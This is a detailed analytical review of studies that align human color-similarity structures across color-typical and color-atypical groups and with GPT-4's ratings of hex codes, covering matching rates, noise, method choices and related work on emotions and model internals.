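The color-atypical groups matched each other slightly better than the typical groups did, but this is weak evidence that color-atypical people resemble one another more than color-typical people do. Each split needed two separate groups of 128, and only 257 color-atypical people were available, so all 20 splits reshuffled almost the same people. The ratings were mostly the same too, because each split used 75 ratings from each person, who had judged only about 81 different pairs. The typical splits overlapped less, but each still used 60% of the sample. With this much overlap, the 20 splits show how much the result depends on who lands in which group, but they are much less informative about what would happen with new participants.

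The color-atypical participants also had a shorter session than the other group, which may have left them less tired, and they had to pass an extra test that removed people who answered dishonestly. Either difference could have made their ratings less noisy.

The color-atypical groups matched each other, which shows that their ratings were good enough to produce a stable structure. If these groups had not matched each other, a failure to match them with color-typical groups could have been due to poor data.

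### What the correlations leave open

Kawakita and colleagues argue that the correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 between the tables did not guarantee a successful match, because simulated structures can fail to align even when their tables have a correlation of about 0.9. They point out in the GPT study that highly correlated tables may match only at the level of groups of colors, not individual colors.

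A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose 93 colors form ten families of nine or ten shades, with shades 1 apart within a family and 5 apart across families. Suppose also that two copies of the table of distances have independent random errors, typically about 0.4 in size, added to every distance. The two copies have a correlation of about 0.9 because both contain the large gap between 1 and 5. But nothing in the distances distinguishes one shade from another within a family, or one family from another, so no method could recover the right matches except by luck.

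Real color judgments evidently don't have this structure. Unlike the correlation alone, the successful match shows that the colors have distinctive patterns of distances to one another and that these patterns recur in a second group of people.

### A positive control

Kawakita and colleagues treat the two within-population comparisons as positive controls, which are tests a method should pass if it works, because two random groups from one population should have nearly the same structure. If the method had failed here, a failure on any other pair of groups would have been impossible to interpret. In the typical pair they illustrate, the plans with a low Gromov-Wasserstein distance also tended to have a high matching rate, so choosing the plan with the lowest distance made sense for these data.

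Because the two groups differ only by chance, the control also shows that this amount of data yields a top-1 rate near 50% even when the underlying structures are essentially the same. A rate of 51% therefore doesn't imply that people with typical color vision disagree about half the colors. The misses probably come from having only about two ratings per pair, from differences between the people who happened to be in each group, and perhaps from searches that stopped before finding the best plan.

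Even groups with identical structures could have failed this test. If exchanging reds with greens had left the average typical structure nearly unchanged, some of the 20 searches would probably have settled on the exchanged matching, and their matching rates would have dropped sharply. No matching rate fell to chance, which supports Palmer's argument that color space lacks the symmetry that a literal inversion would need, at least for these 93 colors and for averaged judgments.

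Averaging limits what the result shows about the members of a group. Suppose one person in four had the swapped experiences from the earlier four-color example, with red exchanged for green and orange for blue. About a quarter of the people in every large random group would then have the swap. The group's average table would have red–orange at 3.25, green–blue at 3.75, orange–green at 5.25, red–blue at 5.75, orange–blue at 6 and red–green at 7. Two such groups would have almost the same table, and since all six distances differ, the search would match red with red without revealing the swapped quarter. When the study came out, Oizumi acknowledged that the team could not say anything about individual differences without aligning individuals.

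The same reasoning applies to the color-atypical groups. Kawakita and colleagues conclude from the 57% rate that color-atypical people share enough structure to align at the group level, even though their deficiencies vary in severity. But two random halves of a varied population have a similar mix of mild and severe cases, so their averages could align well even if a mildly affected person and a dichromat had quite different structures.

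## Why do typical and color-atypical groups fail to align, and what does that show?

The groups probably fail to align because reds and greens lie much closer together in the color-atypical structure, so a wrong correspondence can fit the distances better than the right one. The failure is good evidence that the two groups' average structures differ. If the judgments reflect experience, the groups experience at least some colors differently, though not necessarily all.

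### The result

Kawakita and colleagues randomly drew 128 color-typical and 128 color-atypical participants, matched the two groups' structures without labels, and repeated this 20 times. On average, 3.8% of the 93 colors matched most strongly with the same color in the other group. The same color was among the three strongest matches for 8.3% of colors and among the five strongest for 11.7%. Guessing would give about 1.1%, 3.2% and 5.4%.

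Most of these misses can't be swaps between neighboring shades, because a hypothetical plan that got only the color family right would have a top-5 rate of about 54%. In the pair of groups the article illustrates, similar colors also don't end up close together when the embeddings are overlaid.

Almost all of the 20 draws were close to chance, and the few better ones could account for much of the 3.8% mean top-1 rate. If 18 draws had been exactly at chance, for example, the other two would have needed rates of about 28% to produce that mean.

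On their earlier poster, Kawakita and colleagues reported nearly the same rates between typical and atypical groups (4.3%, 8.0% and 12.5%), with 207 color-atypical people and a different embedding method. The poster's analysis gave a much higher top-1 rate between typical groups than the article's. Many of the participants were probably the same, so this is a check on the analysis, not a replication.

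The Gromov-Wasserstein distance (GWD) was also consistently higher between the two populations than within either one. In the illustrated pair, the alignment matched only one of the 93 colors to itself, although the two tables had a correlation of 0.66 when colors were paired by their usual labels.

Between the typical and color-atypical groups, the plans with the lowest GWD had low matching rates, whereas between typical groups they had high ones. The search settled on wrong correspondences because they fitted the distances better than the other plans it found. This doesn't quite prove that the wrong correspondences fit better than the right one, because the main text gives no GWD for the plan that matches every color with itself. A one-to-one plan that fits better also gives a higher correlation, so a wrong one would have to raise the correlation above 0.66 to beat the right one. The data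 and code are public, so anyone could check this.

### Reds close to greens

Kawakita and colleagues say that a local difference "probably" caused the failure to align. Greenish and reddish colors are far apart in the typical embedding but close together in the atypical one, although the overall shapes of the two structures look similar.

Their account fits the older scaling studies, in which Helm and others found a shortened red–green axis in color-deficient observers. *"Red-Green" or "Brown-Green" Dichromats?* describes a more extreme version in dichromats. That study used confusions among the eleven basic color terms, not similarity ratings. Two dimensions were enough to represent the dichromats' confusions, one running from blue to orange and the other from white to black. Typical trichromats' color naming needs three, including one for red and green.

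The group in the color study probably included many people with milder deficiencies, so its average structure is more likely to have a short red–green axis than none at all. Kawakita and colleagues also cite a 2001 paper by Paramei and colleagues on variations in color vision and a 1992 study by Shepard and Cooper, which used fewer colors to compare blind, color-blind and normally sighted people. Unsupervised alignment also tests whether the difference between the groups is large enough that colors can't be identified from their relations to one another.

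### How one short axis can mislead the search

An invented example with six colors shows how this could happen. In the typical structure, the colors lie in pairs on three axes, with the two colors in each pair on opposite sides of the center. Red and green are each 3 units from the center, yellow and blue are 2, and white and black are 4. The atypical structure is the same except that red and green are only 1 unit from the center.

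The last column of the table gives the atypical distances if red and green are matched with yellow and blue, and yellow and blue with red and green:

| Pair in the typical structure | Typical distance | Atypical distance, same colors | Atypical distance, hues exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red–green | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Yellow–blue | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| White–black | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Red or green with yellow or blue (4 pairs) | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
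| Red or green with white or black (4 pairs) | 5 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Yellow or blue with white or black (4 pairs) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 |

Matching every color with itself has a cost of 1.48, and exchanging the hues has a cost of only 0.95. The correlation between the tables is 0.73 under the usual labels, and it rises to 0.92 under the exchange. The longest distance between two hues is red–green in the typical structure and yellow–blue in the atypical one, and the best plan pairs them. (The shape is symmetric, so mirror images of each plan fit equally well.)

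Yellow and blue haven't moved, but the best plan matches both to the wrong colors. We therefore can't tell from a low matching rate how many colors have moved.

The switch is also abrupt. As the red–green distance shrinks from 6, matching every color with itself remains the best plan until the distance reaches 4, the same as the yellow–blue distance. Just below 4, the exchange becomes the best plan, although the structure has hardly changed. A moderate difference in structure could likewise reduce the matching rate from about 50% to about 4%.

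Real color structures are less symmetric than this one, and the article's text doesn't report which colors were swapped. The example shows that a short red–green axis can cause this kind of failure, but the actual plan may have gone wrong in another way.

### Could noise explain the failure?

Noise can look like a difference between groups. In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age, and do they reveal anything about qualia?*, Bosten and Franklin (2025) argue that noisier ratings from the younger groups explain the apparent changes with age in a related study of children.

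In the color study, the within-group correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 give a rough estimate of the noise. If all the groups shared one underlying structure, a typical and an atypical group should correlate at about √(0.88 × 0.91), or 0.89, but the observed correlation was 0.66. Dividing 0.66 by 0.89, the standard correction for noise, gives an estimated correlation of 0.74 between the noise-free structures. These figures are approximate because they come from single illustrated pairs, but the gap is much too large to dismiss as noise in the ratings.

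### Could the task explain it?

The color-typical and color-atypical participants did different versions of the task, which could have contributed to the groups' failure to align. The strong alignment within each group doesn't rule this out, because everyone in a group did the same version. A consistent effect of the task would have appeared only in comparisons between the groups.

The response scale is the most obvious difference. Color-typical participants chose a number from 0 to 7, and color-atypical participants chose one from −4 to +4, with no zero. Both scales have eight options, and the practice trials attached the same verbal descriptions to corresponding pairs of options. Distances can't be negative, so the researchers presumably converted the second scale before fitting the embedding, but the article doesn't describe how. Adding 4 to each response would turn −1 into 3 and +1 into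 5, leaving no response at 4.

A difference in scale could raise the GWD without any difference in experience. But stretching one table, as in the earlier example with doubled distances, or adding a constant to every distance between two different colors doesn't change which one-to-one plan fits best. A stretched or shifted scale should therefore produce a high GWD with a high matching rate, but Kawakita and colleagues found a high GWD with a low matching rate. A gap in the middle of the scale would distort the distances less evenly, but it would affect any pair with a middling rating, whatever its colors.

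The discs also appeared in different positions for the two groups. Typical participants saw the two discs on opposite sides of the center, within 30 degrees of the horizontal. Atypical participants saw them in two of four possible places, all equally far from the center. This might have made some comparisons harder, but because the program chose the places at random, it doesn't explain why reds would move toward greens in particular.

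Color-atypical participants also judged half as many pairs, but each table still contained the same number of ratings per person.

None of these differences predicts the red–green pattern expected from decades of research on color deficiency. But measuring their effect requires having color-typical people do the version with the −4 to +4 scale and matching their structure with that of the original typical group. If the matching rate were again around 50%, there would be little support left for the task explanation.

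### A mixed group

The color-atypical structure averages mild and severe deficiencies together, so it may not describe any one member of the group. Averaging alone can't produce the difference from the typical group, because if every member had the typical structure, the average would be typical too. But the result applies to the group average, not to each person, and a mildly affected person might align well with typical viewers. The abstract's claim that color-typical people's "red" is not relationally equivalent to color-blind people's "red" is too broad because it isn't restricted to group averages.

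Mixing degrees of deficiency in the color-atypical group may matter more than mixing types. Nagy, Németh and colleagues (2014), in *Variability and systematic differences in normal, protan, and deutan color naming*, asked people to name nearly monochromatic lights using seven basic color terms. People with red-green deficiencies varied widely in the names they chose. Those with long-wavelength deficiencies (protans) and those with medium-wavelength deficiencies (deutans) departed from typical naming in similar ways, although they differed at some wavelengths. Naming is a different task from rating similarity, so this is only indirect evidence about the mixed group in the color study.

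In his lecture, Tsuchiya summarized the result as "Low accuracy between trichromats and deuteranomaly". His summary is more specific than the published evidence, because the article doesn't separate deuteranomaly from other red-green deficiencies. The contrast is also imprecise, since people with deuteranomaly are trichromats too.

### From different structures to different experiences

The argument from the failed match to a difference in experience has three premises:

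1. If both groups had the same experience of every color, the relations among their experiences would be the same.
2. If those relations were the same, the judgments would yield the same measured structure, apart from noise.
3. The measured structures differ by more than noise.

It follows that the groups do not have the same experience of every color, but this means only that at least one of the 93 color experiences differs between them.

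The third premise depends on both the GWD and the matching rate. Identical structures can match at chance if they are symmetric, like the evenly spaced hue circle, but their GWD would be about as low as the within-group baseline. A high GWD together with a low matching rate is much harder to explain if the structures are the same, especially since the typical and atypical structures each aligned well with other samples from their own populations.

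The second premise is the easiest to question. Bosten and Franklin doubt that color similarity judgments can reveal anything about qualia. Even if they can, the ratings might also reflect knowledge of color words. A color-atypical English speaker knows that other people consider red and green very different, and may rate them further apart for that reason. This would make the two groups' measured structures more alike and hide some of the difference in experience.

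A difference in strategy could have the opposite effect. Nagy and colleagues found that color-deficient people named colors better than expected, and suggest that these people used cues other than hue. Someone who has learned to rely on lightness might rate a red and an equally light green as similar, even if the two hues look somewhat different to them. The similarity structure would then make their experiences of the two colors seem closer than they are.

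The Ishihara test provides evidence of a difference in experience without using similarity ratings. If the numbers had stood out as clearly to the color-atypical participants as they do to typical viewers, most of those participants should have been able to read them.

This independent evidence strengthens the conclusion but makes the alignment result less surprising, because researchers selected the color-atypical group for its trouble distinguishing reds from greens. The failed match is a useful check that the method doesn't align every pair of color structures with a substantial correlation.

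### Which colors differ?

The failed match could mean that every color looks different to the two groups, that only reds and greens do, or that their color experiences have no one-to-one correspondence. More than one of these can be true.

The higher GWD most directly supports the claim that no one-to-one correspondence between the two groups preserves distances as well as the correspondences within each group do. The search might have missed such a correspondence, but it would have had to do so in nearly every typical–atypical draw, after finding good matches in all 40 within-group draws. We would also expect no such correspondence for a severe dichromat, because if a red disc and a green disc look the same to her, two clearly different experiences in a typical viewer correspond to a single experience in her.

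The two groups could plausibly differ only in reds, greens and the mixtures that contain them, which would fit the embeddings, the known effects of red-green deficiency, and the reports from people with one typical and one dichromatic eye. But Kawakita and colleagues matched all 93 colors together, and the six-color example shows that such a match can fail for yellow and blue even when their positions have not changed. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, a 2026 proposal for a mathematical theory of qualia, recommends comparing parts of people's structures as well as the whole. For color, an analyst could match only the yellows, blues and greys from the two groups. If these aligned well, the difference would be largely confined to the other colors.

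The claim that every color differs depends on a philosophical assumption. In the IAI commentary, the philosopher Keith Allen argues that one difference changes relations throughout a structure, so someone who sees red differently must see every other color differently too. The six-color example illustrates his point about relations, because every color has a distance to red and to green, and moving these two changes at least one distance for each of the six colors.

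But the changes are very unequal. The squared changes in a color's distances to the other five add up to 21.3 each for red and green, 3.8 each for yellow and blue, and 1.5 each for white and black. If the exact pattern of relations fixes the quality of an experience, all six colors differ in quality between the two structures. On a looser view, white could be practically the same in both. The similarity data can show how much each color's relations have changed, but not how large a change it takes to alter the quality.

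### Are there intermediate structures?

In March 2026, the Argentine news site Infobae reported on remarks Tsuchiya made to *New Scientist* about "intermediate forms" of visual experience. According to the report, some participants act as a bridge between different ways of perceiving color. It describes them only as having an unusual perception of themselves and gives no numbers. The team does not appear to have published a study of these participants. Tsuchiya's slides from October 2025 list work on individuals among ongoing and future projects but don't mention intermediate structures.

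Infobae quotes Tsuchiya as saying that what is red for one group may be green for another, but the published color study doesn't show this. When reds and greens lie close together, it means they are more alike, not that they have swapped places.

Intermediate structures are plausible because red-green deficiencies range from mild to severe. These structures could help identify corresponding colors. If typical viewers aligned with mildly affected people, and mildly affected people with more severely affected ones, an analyst could match red from one group to the next, even though the two ends of the series don't align directly.

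This isn't guaranteed to work. In the six-color example, the series fails where the red–green distance becomes as short as the yellow–blue distance. Two structures on opposite sides of that point match best with their hues exchanged, even if they are very similar. Real color structures may have enough other asymmetries to prevent this.

The existing data allow a limited test of whether the transition is gradual. The researchers could rank the 257 color-atypical participants by how many standard Ishihara plates they read, then match the milder and more severe halves separately with typical groups. Each half would contain about 128 people, the group size that Kawakita and colleagues found necessary for reliable alignment. A clearly higher matching rate for the milder half would be evidence of a gradual transition between group averages, though not yet between individuals.

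## Do language models' color judgments align with human ones?

GPT-4's color judgments aligned with those of color-typical people. Kawakita and colleagues matched the two sets of ratings for 93 colors without using labels, and 85 of the colors in GPT-4's set were paired with the same color in the human set. GPT-3.5's ratings aligned only roughly. Both models were current in 2023, and OpenAI has since replaced them several times. The result describes the numbers GPT-4 gave in reply to a prompt, and it doesn't show that the model is closer to people than people are to one another.

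### Ratings from hex codes

The study built on *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, in which Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) compared similarity ratings from GPT models with human ones. The correlation reached 0.8 for 23 colors. The comparison was supervised, so it could not show whether each color could be identified from its relations to the others alone.

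Kawakita and colleagues also presented colors as text using hex codes. A hex code has six digits in base 16, two each for the amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen. The code for a standard orange is #FFA500, which means red at its maximum of 255, green at 165 and no blue.

In the prompt, the researchers first told the model that people had described pairs of colors using their hex codes. They then gave it two codes and asked for a dissimilarity rating from 0 to 7, where 0–1 meant "Very Similar", 2–3 "Similar", 4–5 "Different" and 6–7 "Very Different". The model could choose any real number in that range but had to reply with the number alone. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, to 0.7. The same question can get different answers at that setting, so they ran the full set of pairs five times for each model and averaged the results.

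For comparison, the researchers also calculated tables of color distances in two standard color spaces, RGB and LAB (CIELAB). In RGB, they used the straight-line distance between two colors' amounts of red, green and blue. LAB arranges colors so that distances roughly match how different the colors look, and the researchers calculated those distances with a refined formula called CIEDE2000.

### The results

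The correlations here are Spearman correlations, which compare only the rank order of the dissimilarities. The matching rate is the top-1 rate, with a chance level of 1.1%.

| Tables compared | Correlation | Matching rate | Colors matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color-typical people and GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% | 85 |
| Color-typical people and GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% | 11 |
| Color-typical people and LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% | 4 |
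| Color-typical people and RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% | 5 |
| Color-typical and color-atypical people | 0.57 | 7.5% | 7 |
| Color-atypical people and GPT-4 | 0.67 | 1.1% | 1 |

LAB has a higher correlation with human judgments than GPT-3.5 does, but a lower matching rate. This can happen because GWOT uses the sizes of the distances, not just their order. GPT-3.5's transport plan mostly matched colors with themselves or with similar ones, and similar colors were close together in the overlaid embeddings. In the LAB plan, similar colors did not correspond.

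GPT-4's structure resembles that of people with typical color vision in particular. When Kawakita and colleagues compared GPT-4 with color-atypical people, only one color matched itself, as expected from guessing. Even so, GPT-4's ratings correlate better with those of color-atypical people (0.67) than color-typical people's ratings do (0.57). The typical people's averages contain noise from individual raters, which would lower their correlation somewhat, but the researchers don't discuss the difference.

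The researchers also tested GPT-4 Vision, a version that accepts images, by showing it patches of color instead of color codes. It also aligned well with color-typical people, though the article describes its matching rate as "slightly lower".

### Is GPT-4 closer to people than people are to each other?

GPT-4's matching rate of 91.4% does not by itself show that it resembles people more closely than they resemble one another, even though two groups of color-typical people in the color study had an average matching rate of only 51%. The human tables in the two studies differ greatly in quality, and the search settings differed as well. For each group in the color study, the researchers used only 75 ratings from each of 128 people, or about 2.2 per pair, and fitted an embedding to fill in the gaps. For the comparison with GPT-4, they averaged the raw ratings of all 426 people, each of whom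 had judged about 150 different pairs, which gives about 15 people per pair.

Noise in human judgments can make a model appear closer to two groups of people than the groups are to each other, even when all three have the same underlying structure. Suppose each group's noisy table correlates with that structure at 0.8. If the groups' errors are independent, their tables will correlate with each other at only 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). A model that reproduced the structure exactly, with no noise, would correlate with each group's table at 0.8.

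A fairer comparison would split the 426 people into two halves, average each half's raw ratings, and match the halves with each other and with GPT-4, using the same search settings. If the two human halves matched each other better than GPT-4 matched either, people would be closer to one another than to GPT-4 despite the extra noise. The opposite result would be harder to interpret, for the reason just given. This comparison would be easy to run because Kawakita and colleagues link to the data and analysis code in the authors' version of the article.

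Even with a high matching rate and a correlation of 0.77, GPT-4 could consistently rate some kinds of color pairs as more different than people do.

### Where does GPT-4's structure come from?

The prompt described each color only by its six digits, so GPT-4 must have used them. It might have calculated a distance from them directly. It might also have linked them to what people write about colors, or to human similarity ratings in its training data.

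Since neither RGB nor LAB aligned with human judgments, Kawakita and colleagues conclude that the models' ratings are not "simple reflections" of these color spaces and must come from something learned from text, or from text and images in the case of GPT-4. They are right that the ratings are not simple reflections, but the matching rates are not the best evidence for this. A rating scale that ends at 7 compresses large differences, whereas distances in RGB and LAB can keep growing. LAB may therefore have failed partly because its distances were on the wrong scale, and a model that calculated LAB distances and then compressed them to fit the rating scale might have aligned much better.

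The correlations test more directly whether GPT-4's ratings were just LAB distances on a different scale. Stretching or squeezing a set of distances doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change a Spearman correlation. Rescaled LAB distances would therefore have correlated with people's ratings at 0.71, as LAB distances do, apart from small effects of rounding and randomness. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.77. RGB distances are even further from that figure, at 0.60.

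The researchers tested two formulas, and their failure doesn't rule out other formulas or a mixture of several. For example, pure red (#FF0000) is exactly as far from magenta (#FF00FF) as from black (#000000) in RGB, but a calculation that first converted the codes to hue, saturation and lightness could treat the two pairs very differently. The prompt does make a long calculation less likely, because GPT-4 had to reply with a number at once, without writing out intermediate steps. GPT-4 Vision's success also suggests that the hex format isn't essential, although an image of a color patch encodes much the same three amounts of light.

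Some of the structure plausibly comes from text about color. In Schloss Lab's *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026), Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that web-scale data contain enough information to learn which colors people associate with which concepts. They also found that people could interpret chart colors chosen using GPT-4's ratings of these associations, in some cases better than colors chosen using human ratings.

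Color words alone would not explain GPT-4's result. If GPT-4 had converted each code into one of the eleven basic English color terms, such as "red" or "brown", and then rated the terms, the search could only have matched the shades within each term at random. On average, that would match one shade per term correctly, or 11 of the 93 colors. GPT-3.5 happened to match 11, which is consistent with a structure that captures families of colors but few individual shades. GPT-4 matched 85, so its ratings must have distinguished shades that share a name.

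Richer descriptions may have a similar limit. Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024), in *The similarity structures between visual judgment and verbal description align*, used GWOT to compare people's judgments of how similar images of materials looked with the similarity of their verbal descriptions. The two structures aligned by broad category, but not image by image. If the same is true of color, a model that learned only from ordinary descriptions would be unlikely to match 91% of individual shades. It seems more likely that the model uses the digits to identify each shade and what it learned in training to judge how different two shades are.

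The third possibility is that GPT-4 learned from human similarity ratings. It probably did not learn from the ones in this study, because OpenAI said most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021, and the first preprint on the color study came out in 2023. Older ratings of color chips were available, but they would have helped only if the model could generalize from them to the 93 hex codes. This explanation is much harder to rule out for newer models, because the ratings and several articles about them are now online. Repeating the study with a 2026 model would require new, unpublished ratings.

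Two changes to the prompt could help separate these explanations. The first would be to tell the model that the digits are in a different order, with blue first and red last. A model that calculates from the digits should be able to adjust, but one that relies on familiar links between codes and color names would probably make characteristic mistakes. The second change would be to include meaningless codes. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) describes a control of this kind for a board game in which players guess a color from a verbal clue. Models given nonsense words as clues still favored certain colors, and their errors with real words often reflected these preferences rather than misunderstandings of the words.

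### Newer models and other languages

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 93-color comparison with language models from 2025 or 2026. Comparing the original two models can't explain why one had 11 matches and the other 85, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differed in size, training data, and whether they had learned from images.

Kawakita and colleagues have not tested the models in other languages. The human participants came from an English-speaking region, and GPT's training data were presumably mostly English. The researchers acknowledge that this shared background may have contributed to the strong alignment. If it did, GPT-4 should align less well with speakers of a language that divides colors differently, such as Russian, which has separate basic words for light and dark blue.

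### Answers and internal representations

Psychologists have long used similarity judgments to infer how people represent things, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends doing the same for language models. But very different internal processes can produce the same ratings. A program that stored the average human ratings would have matched people perfectly without representing color in any other way. Kawakita and colleagues say it is unclear whether GPT-4's internal representations of color resemble those of humans. They could not examine these representations because OpenAI had not made them available.

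Researchers can examine the internal representations of open models. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) studied five text-only models and one that also accepts images, all far smaller than today's leading systems. They gave the models descriptions of colors in up to ten languages. Language models process text in a series of layers. At each layer, the researchers recorded the internal activity for every description and measured how similar these activity patterns were. They compared the similarities with LAB distances between the colors described. The comparison was supervised, and its score would be 1 for identical structures and about 0 for unrelated ones.

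The text-only models agreed only weakly with LAB. On sets of 122 English descriptions, their highest scores were between 0.20 and 0.26, falling to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. In three of the five models, the highest score came before the first layer of processing, so it reflected little more than the individual words. Descriptions with a basic color term, such as "bright red", scored 0.31 to 0.41, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for descriptions without one, such as "dull teal".

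The color structures from different languages agreed better with one another than any of them did with LAB. For descriptions of the same colors in two languages, average agreement ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 at the start of the network, depending on the model, and from 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn a structure of color language that is partly shared across languages, rather than the structure of color perception.

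The two studies measured different things, so this result need not conflict with GPT-4's success. LAB is an imperfect stand-in for human judgments and failed to align with them in the GPT study, so a model could agree poorly with LAB and still agree well with people. Loyola and colleagues also averaged the activity for each description without asking the model to compare two colors, so they would have missed any structure that appears only when a model has to rate them. The activity does contain information about color, since a simple classifier could use one layer of the model Mistral-7B to tell warm colors from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. Their claim that agreement with LAB predicts accuracy on such tasks has weaker support, since only 12.5% of the 120 correlations they tested were statistically significant.

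Studies of image-processing networks give mixed evidence on how much language contributes to human-like color judgments. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) reports that Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with human color-similarity judgments in 2025, using GWOT among other methods. CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, seemed to come closest to people. Igali and Shamoi's own study instead compared eleven networks with a model of overlapping color categories based on a survey of 2,496 people. The two that matched it best had learned without language, by filling in missing parts of images. Their correlations with the human categories were about 0.67, and no other network exceeded 0.58. *Categorical Colour Perception in artificial networks* reports an intermediate result. Networks trained only on images matched human color categories to a significant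 extent, and networks trained on images and text accounted for the rest of the human data.

None of these studies bears directly on whether a model experiences color. In the forum post *Is “red” for GPT-4 the same as “red” for you?*, written after the first preprint of the color study, independent researcher Yusuke Hayashi proposed applying the study's method to GPT-4. A commenter replied that a network trained to reproduce human perceptions could plausibly acquire a similar structure without feeling anything.

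### From colors to emotions

The closest extension of the GPT study uses short videos instead of colors, and reports of emotion instead of similarity ratings. In *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025) used an existing set of 550 clips that 166 Japanese participants had rated for 80 emotions, with four people rating each emotion. They asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to estimate the same ratings from the videos. Two clips count as similar if their patterns of ratings across the 80 emotions are similar.

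Unlike the GPT study, this one includes a human baseline from the same data. The researchers divided the four raters for each emotion into two pairs and compared the resulting structures. They also sorted the clips into ten categories by the emotions people reported, and checked how often GWOT matched a clip with one from the same category:

| | Correlation | Same clip | Same category |
|---|---|---|---|
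| People with people | 0.86 | 16.4% | 66.2% |
| People with Gemini | 0.56 | 2.4% | 50.5% |
| Chance | 0.00 | 1.0–1.2% | 17–19% |

Gemini captured the broad categories fairly well but matched few individual clips. The "same clip" figures are not comparable with the color matching rates, because the clip comparison has many more items and counts a clip as matched if the plan gives any weight to the same clip, even if another clip gets more.

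For individual clips, Gemini's ratings had an average correlation of 0.37 with human ratings, while the two human groups had an average correlation of 0.31 with each other. Asanuma and colleagues describe Gemini's accuracy as higher than the usual agreement among people, but noise distorts this comparison, as it does the one between 91.4% and 51%. Each human group averaged two raters per emotion, whereas the comparison with Gemini used the average of all four. If two-person averages correlate at 0.31, the standard formula for pooling raters gives a reliability of about 0.48 for four-person averages. A model that gave the true average human response to every clip would then have a correlation of about 0.69 (the square root of 0.48) with the human ratings, and Gemini's correlation was a little over half of that.

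A second set of about 2,200 shorter clips had only averaged human ratings, so it could be used to compare models but not groups of people. Gemini matched 54.6% of clips to the right category, GPT-4.1 45.8% and the small open model Molmo-7B-D 20.3%, with chance at 15.6%. Some of Gemini's lead may be because it was given the whole video, while the other two got six still frames from each clip. All three models matched fewer than 2% of the individual clips.

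Gemini did best on clips where a single frame is enough to suggest the emotion, such as a needle piercing skin. It did worse when the emotion depended on understanding the situation. In one clip, a person on a sled narrowly avoids being hit by a car. People mostly reported relief, but Gemini's highest rating was for amusement.

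## How much do the results depend on the choice of method?

Matching rates depend heavily on the method, but the contrast between color-typical and color-atypical people has held up in every analysis the team has published. In three analyses with different processing, search settings or scoring, the top-1 matching rate between the two populations was 3.8%, 4.3% and 7.5%. In two of these analyses, typical groups were also matched with each other, at rates of 51% and 76%. The team has systematically varied only group size, so it is often impossible to tell which choice of method caused a difference.

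### The amount of data

Kawakita and colleagues repeated the color study's analysis with groups of 16, 32, 64 and 128 people. Each person gave 75 ratings, so the groups supplied 1,200, 2,400, 4,800 and 9,600 ratings, or between 0.3 and 2.2 for each pair of colors. The matching was clearly above chance in every random draw only with 128 people. This criterion is strict because a smaller group could do well in most draws and still fail it.

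The number of ratings probably matters more than the number of people. In the earlier poster, Kawakita and colleagues used groups of 85 or 86 people, but each person had judged up to 162 pairs. If they used all of these ratings, each group had about 13,800 ratings, more than the groups of 128 people had in the article.

A shortage of data probably explains many of the misses between typical groups, but it is unlikely to explain the failure to match typical with color-atypical groups. When Kawakita and colleagues pooled everyone's ratings for the GPT study, they had about 15 per pair from typical people and almost five from color-atypical people, and the matching rate was still only 7.5%.

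### Fitted distances or raw averages

The two published articles compare typical and color-atypical people in quite different ways:

| | Color study | GPT study |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | 128 and 128 | 426 and 257 |
| Distances | From a fitted embedding | Raw averages, scaled from 0 to 1 |
| Search runs | 200 | 500 |
| Range of ε | 0.02 to 0.2 | 0.0001 to 0.1 |
| Top-1 matching rate | 3.8%, mean of 20 draws | 7.5%, one comparison |

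The two rates are compatible, because a few of the color study's 20 draws were well above its average. A rate of 7.5% means seven colors were matched correctly, and a random one-to-one matching gets seven or more right less than once in ten thousand tries. The two structures therefore seem to share a little information about individual colors, but far too little to identify most of them.

Fitting an embedding removes some of the noise in the ratings. If red and orange are each close to a certain pink, the embedding can't place them far apart, even if a few careless answers make their average dissimilarity rating large. This should raise the matching rate when the groups share a structure. The fitting program treats all 93 colors alike, so ratings with no pattern would produce embeddings that match no better than chance.

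Nobody has published a comparison that isolates the effect of fitting by matching the same two groups twice, once with fitted distances and once with raw averages. This would require larger groups, because the groups of 128 have too many unrated pairs.

The poster's 75.8% comes from scoring nearest neighbors after a rotation, while the article's 51% comes directly from the plan. Scoring after a rotation is more forgiving because a rotation moves all the colors together. In three dimensions, it has only three angles, so it can't swap two neighboring reds without moving the other colors. If the plan swaps a few pairs of neighbors, the rotation largely averages out these errors. The 75.8% is a valid measure of how well the two shapes overlap, but it isn't comparable with the 51% or with GPT-4's 91.4%.

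### Search settings

The two searches over ε were probably more alike than they look in the table, because only the size of ε relative to the squared distances matters. If every distance is seven times as long, the squared distances are 49 times as large, and ε must be too to have the same effect. The GPT study's distances run from 0 to 1. The color study fitted its distances to ratings on a scale of 0 to 7, and the article doesn't mention rescaling them. If the largest were close to 7, the color study's range of 0.02 to 0.2 would correspond to about 0.0004 to 0.004 on the GPT study's scale, well inside the range used there. The GPT study spaced its 500 values evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about 167 of them would fall in this interval, not many fewer than the color study's 200.

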